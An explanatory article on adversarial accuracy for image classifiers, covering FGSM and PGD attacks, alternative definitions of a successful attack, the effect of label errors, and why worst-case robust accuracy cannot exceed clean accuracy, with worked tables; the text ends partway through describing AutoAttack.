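# Adversarial accuracy: how it is computed, why it depends on true labels, and when it exceeds clean accuracy

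## What adversarial accuracy measures

Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that a machine-learning model classifies correctly after an attack has altered them to make the model misclassify them. Researchers use it, mostly with image classifiers, to measure how well a model withstands deliberate manipulation. To compute it, they need a trained model, test inputs with known answers, and an attack, which is a procedure that returns a slightly changed copy of an input.

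A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and returning the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a dataset that much of this research relies on, holds small colour images in ten classes, among them frog, ship and truck. Each image comes with a true label y, the class that the dataset records as correct. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs for which the model's answer equals that label:

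clean accuracy = (1/n) × (number of inputs with f(x) = y)

Here n is the number of test inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a clean accuracy of 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, or about 9,520 of the 10,000 test images classified correctly.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A network with a score like that can still misclassify images nearly identical to ones it gets right. An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that has been changed slightly, in a way chosen to make the model get it wrong. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the standard illustration, in which a network labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small to notice.

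The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated distance. For images, the usual distance is ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single colour value.

With a budget of ε = 8/255, an attacker can change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each) by at most 8 on the usual scale of whole numbers from 0 to 255. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. If the picture shows a frog, a person still sees a frog after the changes, but an undefended network may well classify it as a truck. The budget is written as a fraction because most software rescales colour values to run from 0 to 1. Some papers keep the original scale, where the same budget is ε = 8.

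Some studies instead use the ℓ2 distance, the straight-line length of the whole change, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily if the rest stay almost the same. With either measure, the budget must be small enough that the right answer does not change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) uses budgets chosen in the literature to meet this requirement, so every permitted version of a frog picture should still show a frog. This assumption lets an evaluator score an altered image against the original's label. Other definitions of an error exist, but they nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small perturbations (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*).

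### How FGSM and PGD alter an input

Most attacks start from the loss L(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's parameters, x is the image and y is its true label. The loss is lower when the model assigns the true label a higher probability. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attack holds θ fixed and changes the image to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value in the image increases. Computing the gradient requires full access to the model, which researchers call the "white-box" setting.

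The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, uses the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it with this formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry in the gradient with +1 or −1, according to its sign. Multiplying by ε then gives the change to each colour value, so all 3,072 values in the frog picture move at once by the full budget, each in the direction that raises the loss. If the gradient is positive for the red value and negative for the green one, the red goes from 120 to 128 and the green from 90 to 82.

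Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small perturbations do so much damage. If there are d input values and the weights have an average magnitude of m, a perturbation can shift the sum by up to ε × m × d. No single value changes by more than ε, but the maximum shift grows with the number of values, and images have thousands. For a linear classifier that separates two classes, FGSM therefore finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

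Deep networks are only roughly linear. The gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a few levels further on, so one large step can miss a perturbation that would have worked. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size, smaller than ε. Each round has two parts. First, every colour value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss at the current image. Then the projection, written Π, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 could go to 122, 124, 126 and 128. One more upward step would take it to 130, and the projection would return it to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value turns round, which FGSM has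 no means of doing. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls an earlier iterated version of FGSM the basic iterative method. This method starts from the clean image and moves each pixel value by one level per step.

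Adversarial training uses these attacks to defend the model. Each training step attacks the current model, then adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, which keep their true labels. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a minimisation problem containing a maximisation problem, since the attack searches for the perturbation with the highest loss and the training searches for the parameters that minimise that loss.

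### The formula and its names

Once an attack has produced an altered copy x′ of every test input, the score follows the same pattern as clean accuracy:

adversarial accuracy = (1/n) × (number of inputs with f(x′) = y)

Only the input has changed. The label is still the original input's true label, and n is still the total number of test inputs, including those the model got wrong before any attack.

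Adversarial accuracy combines errors caused by the attack with errors the model already makes on clean images. After adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8. Its error rate under attack was thus 54.2%, but it had already misclassified 12.7% of the clean images. The attack success rate, by contrast, usually covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

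The score depends on the attack as well as the model. The same network, with the same budget, scored 56.1% under FGSM and 50.0% under seven steps of PGD. Unlike clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy is close to meaningless when reported without the attack and budget.

Adversarial accuracy has several names. Mądry and colleagues write of "natural and adversarial accuracy", while *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses both "adversarial accuracy" and "robust accuracy" for the same column of figures. "Accuracy under attack" is also common. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that alter only a few pixels, defines robust accuracy as the percentage of all evaluation points that are "correctly classified and not broken". *RobustBench* uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to be right under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every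 perturbation for a large network, so evaluators run attacks and report the percentage of points the model still classifies correctly. "Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy", described in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), is an unrelated privacy measure for synthetic data.

### From the first examples to public leaderboards

The researchers who first found adversarial examples in deep networks used an optimisation method that was too slow to be practical for large-scale testing and training. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, which was fast enough to attack an entire test set, and they reported the result as a single error rate. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Adversarial training with FGSM reduced the error rate for the same kind of network to 17.9%, which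 means adversarial accuracy rose from 10.6% to 82.1%.

Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and reported accuracy on clean and attacked images for several budgets. Accuracy under a single-step attack evidently indicated little about accuracy under an iterated one. At ε = 8, their adversarially trained network scored 74.5% under a single-step attack, compared with 77.6% on clean images. An iterated attack with the same budget reduced the accuracy of a network trained in the same way to 3.0%.

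In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to both train and test their networks. They also invited others to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in a public challenge, and many researchers went on to test new attacks on them. Most researchers who proposed new defences, however, still computed their own scores, using attack settings they had chosen themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much this had inflated the published scores. They assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. The score was lower than the published one in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

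AutoAttack made it possible to rank models using a shared attack. Earlier competitions, in 2017 and 2018, closed at a deadline and so could not cover later defences, and a site called RobustML relied on outside evaluations that were seldom submitted. RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues presented in 2021, runs AutoAttack on every model at fixed budgets, such as 8/255 in the ℓ∞ distance for CIFAR-10, and lists adversarial accuracy next to clean accuracy. It remains the reference benchmark, with AutoAttack as its standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

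Bunzel counted 186 adversarially trained models on its leaderboards, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Those 98 average 87.49% accuracy on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The highest AutoAttack accuracy among them is 75.28%, up from 45.8% on an easier test in 2017, but still about 18 points below the same model's clean accuracy of 93.6%.

Attacks are meant to cause mistakes, so adversarial accuracy is expected to be lower than clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues divided accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones and wrote that, for a successful attack, this ratio should never exceed 1, because a higher ratio would imply that "the adversary is actually helpful". But they also reported a network that classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 88.7% of them after FGSM had altered them at ε = 8.

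## Choosing the label to score against

Adversarial accuracy compares the model's prediction on a perturbed input with the true label of the original input. An evaluator could instead compare it with the model's prediction on the original input, or with the true class of the perturbed input. The choice can change whether an attack counts as successful. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) notes that papers often leave this choice implicit.

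### Three definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare the new prediction with. As before, f(x) is the model's prediction on the original input x, and x′ is the perturbed copy. The true class, written c(x), is the class that an input really belongs to, whatever the dataset records. An attack succeeds under each definition on the following condition:

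- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's answer differs from its answer before the attack.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The model's answer differs from the true class of the original input.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model's answer differs from the true class of the perturbed input.

Adversarial accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition, with the dataset's label y standing in for c(x). Wang and colleagues state this explicitly, and it remains the usual choice. For example, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no permitted perturbation moves the prediction away from the original image's correct class. This choice is practical because the test set supplies y, whereas nobody has labelled x′. The prediction-change definition needs no true label. According to *The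 Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks used it, as did much of the work that followed.

All three definitions agree if two assumptions hold. Initial correctness means that the model classifies the original input correctly, so f(x) = c(x). Truth proximity means that a perturbation within the budget never changes the true class, so c(x′) = c(x). Truth proximity alone makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions identical, since both then compare the new prediction with the same class. If initial correctness also holds, the original prediction is that same class, so the prediction-change definition agrees with the other two.

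### Four inputs and four scores

Suppose a test set has four images of a handwritten 3, and an attack returns one perturbed copy of each. In image D, the perturbation changes the digit so much that people now read it as an 8. The other three still show a 3.

| Input | Prediction before | Prediction after | True class after | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Agreement with original prediction | Error-region accuracy |
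|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| C | 5 | 5 | 3 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| D | 3 | 3 | 8 | right | right | right | wrong |
| Score | | | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Three of the scores are 50%, but a different pair of examples fails in each: B and C for clean accuracy, A and C for adversarial accuracy, and A and B for agreement with the original prediction. Error-region accuracy is 25% because only B's final prediction matches what the perturbed image shows.

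Input A meets both assumptions, and all three definitions count it as a successful attack. B and C violate initial correctness, as some inputs will for any model with clean accuracy below 100%. Inputs like B can raise adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy, because the attack turns a wrong answer into a right one. If a second input like B replaced A, clean accuracy would fall to 25% and adversarial accuracy would rise to 75%. Agreement with the original prediction would stay at 50%, because the attack changes the model's answer on both A and inputs like B.

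The table scores only the copy that the attack returned. Diochnos and colleagues define risk more strictly, counting an input as a failure if any version within the budget meets the condition. The original image is within the budget, and B's answer was wrong before the attack, so B would fail under their corrupted-instance and error-region definitions.

Input D violates truth proximity. A perfect classifier would answer "8" for the perturbed image, and adversarial accuracy would count that answer as an error. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier always scores 100%, which is one reason Diochnos and colleagues recommend that definition as the default.

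They also worked through a problem in which the definitions give very different results. The inputs are strings of random bits, and the true rule and the model's learned rule both output "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule's list has 5 bits, and the model's list has the same 5 plus 15 unnecessary ones. In a typical input, about 10 of the model's 20 bits are 0, so an attacker must flip about 10 bits to change its output from "no" to "yes". This makes the model hard to attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, an attacker usually needs only two or three flips, because that is how many of the true rule's 5 bits are likely to be 0. Flipping those bits makes "yes" the right answer while the model still outputs "no".

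### When a perturbation changes the true class

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced inputs like D from MNIST digits. For each test image, their algorithm found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and the team counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one. With ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, the algorithm changed the digit in 21% of images and hand editing in 26%. With ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

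The researchers tested these images on a model with a certificate, a mathematical proof that for at least 87% of MNIST test images, no perturbation of up to 0.4 could move the prediction away from the original label. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered at this budget, the model matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labels people now gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but it covers images in which the digit has changed and the prediction should change too.

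Scoring against the old label gives a model credit for these unchanged predictions, and adversarial training can make them more common. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on the images whose digit had changed at ε = 0.3. An undefended network gave the new digit for 33% of them, while Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with PGD at the same budget, never did. The sample is small, drawn from only 100 altered images, but models trained with larger budgets did steadily worse on this kind of input.

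These budgets are about ten times the 8/255 that is standard for CIFAR-10, where truth proximity is a safer assumption but still fails for some images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that scored 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, then examined the 2,629 attacked images it had misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 classified each one. The team kept an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

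By this test, 727 images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same class as the network, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable picture of that class. Scoring against the old label counted the network's answer as wrong in these cases. The rest of the 727 showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49%, or 7,371 correct out of 9,273.

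A small panel of three people from the research team checked only the images that the network got wrong. Any image like D, whose class had changed but whose prediction had not, was still counted among the 7,371 successes. The higher figure therefore corrects for images wrongly counted as failures but not for those wrongly counted as successes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two further examples at 8/255. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, saw a perturbed house as a road and a perturbed sea as a mountain, the same classes the attacked model had predicted.

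A different measure of distance would probably not solve the problem. It would have to place every input of the same class closer to the original than any input of another class, so that a budget could separate the two. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because with that distance, any input could be classified correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

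An evaluator who wants the error-region score for real images therefore needs people to label the perturbed copies. Robust classifiers are poor substitutes for people on contested images, although using one to supply the labels would save money. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes 1,008 images generated to make pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagree confidently. The four classifiers predicted individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about chance, while the majority view of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time. These images were chosen to be difficult for the classifiers, which did better than chance on images designed to divide other pairs, but still worse than the human majority.

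### Limiting the attacker or recomputing the class

*Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) proposed a limit on the attacker that would let evaluators use large budgets. In the paper's toy example, a point of class A lies at (1, 1) and a point of class B lies at (2, 1). With a budget of ε = 1, the attacker can move the first point onto the second. A model that predicts B there classifies the clean B point correctly but the attacked A point incorrectly. No model can score 100% on both clean and adversarial accuracy, because the two measures require different predictions at (2, 1).

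Their solution uses the Voronoi cell of a data point, which is the region closer to that point than to any other data point. The attacker must stay inside both this cell and the ordinary budget:

allowed region = Vor(x) ∩ B(x, ε)

Here Vor(x) is the cell around x, and B(x, ε) is the set of points within distance ε of x. In the toy example, the attacker can push the A point towards the B point but must stop short of the midpoint at (1.5, 1). Since cells never overlap, a model can correctly classify every data point and every allowed perturbation of it, however large ε is. If ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, the restriction has no effect, so the score equals ordinary adversarial accuracy.

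Kim and colleagues also proved that, as ε grows without limit, the nearest-neighbour classifier achieves the best possible score on the training data. This classifier gives every input the label of its closest data point. When ε is large, the measure therefore amounts to agreement with the nearest-neighbour classifier. The measure covers only a fixed set of data points, not performance on new ones. It also does not ensure that a perturbed input keeps its true class. For example, adding a few strokes could turn a 3 into an 8 while leaving the image closer to the original 3 than to any 8 in the dataset.

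With artificial data, researchers can recompute the true class after the attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used inputs made of numbers between 0 and 1, divided into one block for each class. The true class was the one whose block had the largest sum. After PGD had altered an input, they added up the blocks again and counted the attack as successful only if the prediction had changed and the true class had not.

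Suppose class 2 has a total of 0.80 and class 6 has 0.70. If the attack shifts these totals to 0.77 and 0.73, class 2 is still the right answer, so a model that switches to class 6 is wrong. If the attack shifts them to 0.74 and 0.76, class 6 becomes the right answer, so a model that switches to it is correct.

This rule removes undeserved failures, but it differs from the error-region definition for three of the four inputs in the table. It counts B as a successful attack because the prediction changes and the true class does not, even though the model ends up right. It counts C and D as unsuccessful because the prediction stays the same, even though the model ends up wrong on both. Cases like B and C should be rare in these experiments, since the models classified more than 95% of inputs correctly. For photographs, which have no formula for the true class, Stevinson and colleagues used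 the original label instead.

### Errors in the recorded labels

A label can also be wrong before any attack. Suppose a dataset labels a photograph of a cat as "dog". If a model answers "cat", clean accuracy counts that answer as an error. If a perturbation then changes the answer to "dog", adversarial accuracy counts it as correct. This can easily happen when an attack pushes the model away from its own prediction, regardless of the recorded label.

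Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how common wrong labels are in ten datasets. An algorithm flagged the items whose labels disagreed most with a model's predictions. Five paid workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two datasets with the most flagged items, where they checked a random sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

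| Dataset | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | online posts | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
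| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |

These figures are best read as minimums, because the workers checked only the items the algorithm had flagged. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared each CIFAR-10 test label with about 50 human votes and found that the most common vote was for another class in 0.8% of images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) used trained annotators to relabel the whole ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Guo reports a figure of 15.7% under an earlier relabelling, and the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

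The share of wrong labels limits how much they can distort a score. If 0.8% of the labels are wrong, correcting them can change clean or adversarial accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, wrong labels can therefore account for less than one point of any excess of adversarial over clean accuracy. On ImageNet, they could in principle account for much more. The network that Kurakin and colleagues reported scored 12.1 points higher under FGSM than on clean images, and Volkov and colleagues found that about the same percentage of labels were wrong. But label errors could explain the whole excess only if the network disagreed with almost every wrong label before the attack and matched it afterwards.

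Wrong labels matter more when an evaluator looks only at the images a model misclassified, as when investigating a surprisingly high adversarial accuracy. Guo found that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, and that 28% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group misclassified, 61% had a wrong label. If an attack appears to correct many of a model's mistakes on ImageNet, many of the model's original predictions for those images may have been right.

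Some ImageNet labels are correct but incomplete. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class, and that 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. One photograph is labeled "computer mouse" but also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. If a perturbation changes a model's answer from the mouse to the keyboard, adversarial accuracy drops even though the new answer is also correct. A change from the keyboard to the mouse raises adversarial accuracy even though the first answer was already correct.

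Label errors can also favour some models over others. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on the mislabelled images in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models, but a modest rise in the share of mislabelled images would have changed it. On ImageNet, for example, a rise of 6% would put the small ResNet-18 ahead of the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. These comparisons used clean images, so they do not measure how far label errors affect rankings by adversarial accuracy.

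Adversarial training may change how often a model agrees with wrong labels. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found mislabelled images in the training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks tend to memorise such labels under ordinary training, but adversarially trained networks failed to learn some of them. If a test set contains similar errors, predicting the true class of a mislabelled image lowers a network's measured accuracy. But the adversarially trained networks also failed to learn some unusual images with correct labels, so a robust model's disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

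Memorising wrong training labels lowers adversarial accuracy even when the test labels are all correct. Sanyal and colleagues proved that if a model fits every label in a large enough training set with some random errors, attackers can make it fail by moving a correctly classified input to a nearby mislabelled training point. Clean accuracy can stay high because few unperturbed inputs fall exactly on those points.

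### What can be measured without true labels

An evaluator with no labels can still measure how often the attack leaves the model's answer unchanged, or how large a perturbation it takes to change the answer. Neither measurement distinguishes a new mistake from a corrected one, since the answer changes for both A and B in the table. Wang and colleagues reject prediction change as a measure of overall performance because a model that gives every input the same answer would have perfect agreement but could be wrong every time.

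Agreement does limit how far adversarial accuracy can be from clean accuracy. An input whose prediction stays the same is either right in both scores or wrong in both, so only changed predictions can produce a difference:

|adversarial accuracy − clean accuracy| ≤ 1 − agreement

If the attack leaves 90% of predictions unchanged, clean and adversarial accuracy differ by at most 10 percentage points. Finding out which is higher requires the true labels.

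## Choosing the attack, and why a worst-case score cannot exceed clean accuracy

With the label settled, an evaluator must choose which altered versions of each input to test. The single-attack score applies the earlier formula for adversarial accuracy to one version, the copy x′ that a given attack returns. The worst-case score counts an input as correct only if the model is right on every version within the budget, including the unperturbed one:

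worst-case score = (1/n) × (number of inputs with f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ)

Here δ (delta) is any perturbation no larger than ε. The single-attack score can be higher than clean accuracy, but the worst-case score cannot.

### The proof

The budget sets a maximum size for a perturbation but no minimum, so it always allows the zero perturbation, δ = 0. If an input counts as correct in the worst-case score, the model must therefore be right on x + 0, which is x itself. That input then counts as correct in clean accuracy too. Since this is true of every such input, and both scores divide by the same n:

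worst-case score ≤ clean accuracy

An input that the model gets wrong before the attack can never count as correct, even if some perturbation would fix the answer. The proof holds for any deterministic model, distance and budget, even when some labels are wrong, because both scores use the same labels. The worst-case score also cannot rise as the budget grows, since a budget of 8/255 allows every perturbation that 4/255 allows.

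The single-attack score can exceed clean accuracy, because x′ usually differs from x and the model can be wrong on x but right on x′. It is also at least as high as the worst-case score, because a model that is right on every allowed version of an input is right on x′.

### Five inputs and two attacks

Suppose an evaluator runs attacks A and B on the same five inputs. In the table, 1 means the model is right and 0 means it is wrong.

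| Input | Clean | Attack A | Attack B | Minimum of A and B | Minimum of A, B and clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 60% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Attack A makes the model wrong on input 2 but right on inputs 4 and 5, so its score is 20 points above clean accuracy. Attack B makes the model wrong on input 1 but right on input 5, so the score stays at 60%. Together, the attacks defeat the model on two of the three inputs it originally got right, but someone who saw only the two scores could miss this because neither is below clean accuracy.

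The per-input minimum counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks, which gives 40%. This still counts input 5, which the model got wrong before any attack. Including the clean column in the minimum removes input 5 and gives 20%. Without that column, even a per-input minimum can exceed clean accuracy. For example, if the model had been right on all five of B's copies, the minimum of A and B would have been 80%.

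Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compared ways of combining attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.8%. The network scored 62.3% under ordinary PGD in the ℓ∞ distance. They then made 110 perturbed copies of each image by varying the loss function and the model used to make the perturbations. The mean of the 110 scores was 77.6%, the lowest single score was 60.9%, and the per-image minimum was 56.5%. Adding weak attacks raised the mean well above the ordinary PGD score, but it could not raise the per-image minimum.

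Including other distances and attacks that shift pixels' positions gave 660 copies of each image. The mean score was then 69.2%, the lowest 25.5% and the per-image minimum 0.9%. Most of the extra drop came from adding the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The 0.9% covers a much wider set of changes than the usual budget permits, so only the 56.5% is comparable with ordinary scores.

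### How a measured score escapes the proof

A reported score can exceed clean accuracy if the evaluation departs from the worst-case definition in any of these ways:

- The evaluator keeps only the attack's last step. A model may misclassify an image at step 5 of PGD and classify it correctly again at step 20, but only step 20 affects the score.
- The evaluator omits the clean input. PGD with a random start may never test the original image. Xia and colleagues' rule requires correct answers on all 660 perturbed copies but does not list the original. With so many copies this hardly matters, but with one or two it can.
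- The attacker makes the perturbations on another model. Such a transfer attack follows the other model's gradients, which may not point towards mistakes in the model under test.
- The model is random. It may be wrong on the clean input in one run and right on the same input in the next, so "the model's answer" is no longer a single fact.
- The two scores use different samples or preprocessing. Attacks are slow, and Croce and Hein note that some published scores cover only part of the test set. A model with 87% clean accuracy on 10,000 images could easily score 89% on a random 500. Resizing or cropping the images differently before the attack also changes the inputs.

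Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, show that a transfer attack may change few of a model's predictions. They define the success rate as the share of predictions that change, whether or not the original predictions were correct. One of the strongest transfer attacks had a success rate of 87.39% on ImageNet, but 2.17% against a defence from 2020. Adversarial accuracy on the defended model is therefore within 2.17 points of clean accuracy on the same images.

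Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, tested a randomised model that scored higher under attack. It picked one of three networks at random for each query. On 500 CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy was 66% (±6 points) before the attack and 67% (±5 points) under PGD, with 99% margins of error, so the difference is no evidence that the attack raised accuracy. Boytsov and colleagues also warn that a model can be random by accident, for example if software leaves it in training mode, where dropout still switches off random units.

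### Accuracy at each step of an attack

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, measured what happens when an attack continues after it has succeeded. They recorded a network's prediction after every step and computed two figures:

- Instantaneous accuracy at step k is the share of inputs whose prediction after k steps equals the original prediction.
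- Cumulative accuracy at step k is the share of inputs whose prediction has equalled the original one at every step from 1 to k.

Suppose a network classifies an image of a frog correctly at first, as a truck after steps 1 and 2, and as a frog again after step 3. At step 3, the image counts as correct in instantaneous accuracy but as incorrect in cumulative accuracy.

Cumulative accuracy can never rise, by definition. In the experiment, which used two iterated attacks with ε = 0.1 and steps of 0.01, instantaneous accuracy moved up and down. It fell more slowly than cumulative accuracy and levelled off at a much higher value. The attacks had therefore changed the prediction on many images and then, by adding more perturbation, changed it back.

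An attack can turn a wrong answer back into a correct one while still raising the loss. This is possible because the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the model gives the true class. Suppose the true class is frog, and at one step the model gives frog 45%, truck 50% and ship 5%, so its answer is wrong. At a later step it gives frog 40%, truck 30% and ship 30%. The loss is higher because the probability of frog has fallen, but frog is now the top answer. Xia and colleagues built a small three-class network in which the allowed input with the highest loss is classified correctly. An attack can avoid this problem by checking the prediction at every step instead of keeping only the copy with the highest loss.

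Both of Sanyal and colleagues' figures compare predictions under attack with the original prediction, not the true label, so they start at 100% and cannot show whether accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy. An evaluator can use the true label instead and include the clean image as step 0. Both figures then start at clean accuracy. The cumulative figure can never increase from there, but the instantaneous one may rise above clean accuracy.

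### Upper and lower bounds

Even if colour values could change only by whole numbers, a budget of 8/255 would allow 17 options for most of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. That makes up to 17³⁰⁷² versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits, which is too many to test. Exact methods that avoid testing every version do not scale to large networks either. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

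An attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If it finds a permitted version that the model gets wrong, the input fails the worst-case test. If it finds none, such a version may still exist, so the measured score may include inputs that a better attack would remove. The score never leaves out an input for which the model gets every permitted version right.

Certified methods give a lower bound, because they count an input only after proving that no permitted perturbation can change the right answer. One common method calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit could take if every pixel varied within the budget. If the true class's lowest possible score is still above every other class's highest possible score, the input is safe. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the method fails to certify some inputs that are in fact safe. Together,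 the bounds give:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case score ≤ accuracy under attack

The bounds can be close. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%, so its worst-case score lies within a 0.4-point range. But its developers trained it to be easy to certify, and its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. On MNIST, Croce and Hein tested a similar network with a certified lower bound of 93.32% and found an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. For networks trained without certification in mind, the lower bound is often far too low to be useful, so RobustBench ranks models by upper bounds.

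### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack starts by classifying the unperturbed inputs and sets aside those the model gets wrong. A copy of its code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software, logs this initial accuracy and then gives each attack only the inputs that have survived so far. An initially wrong input can never return to the count, so the final score cannot exceed the initial accuracy. The four attacks run in this order:

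1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss and sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and takes 100 of them. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.
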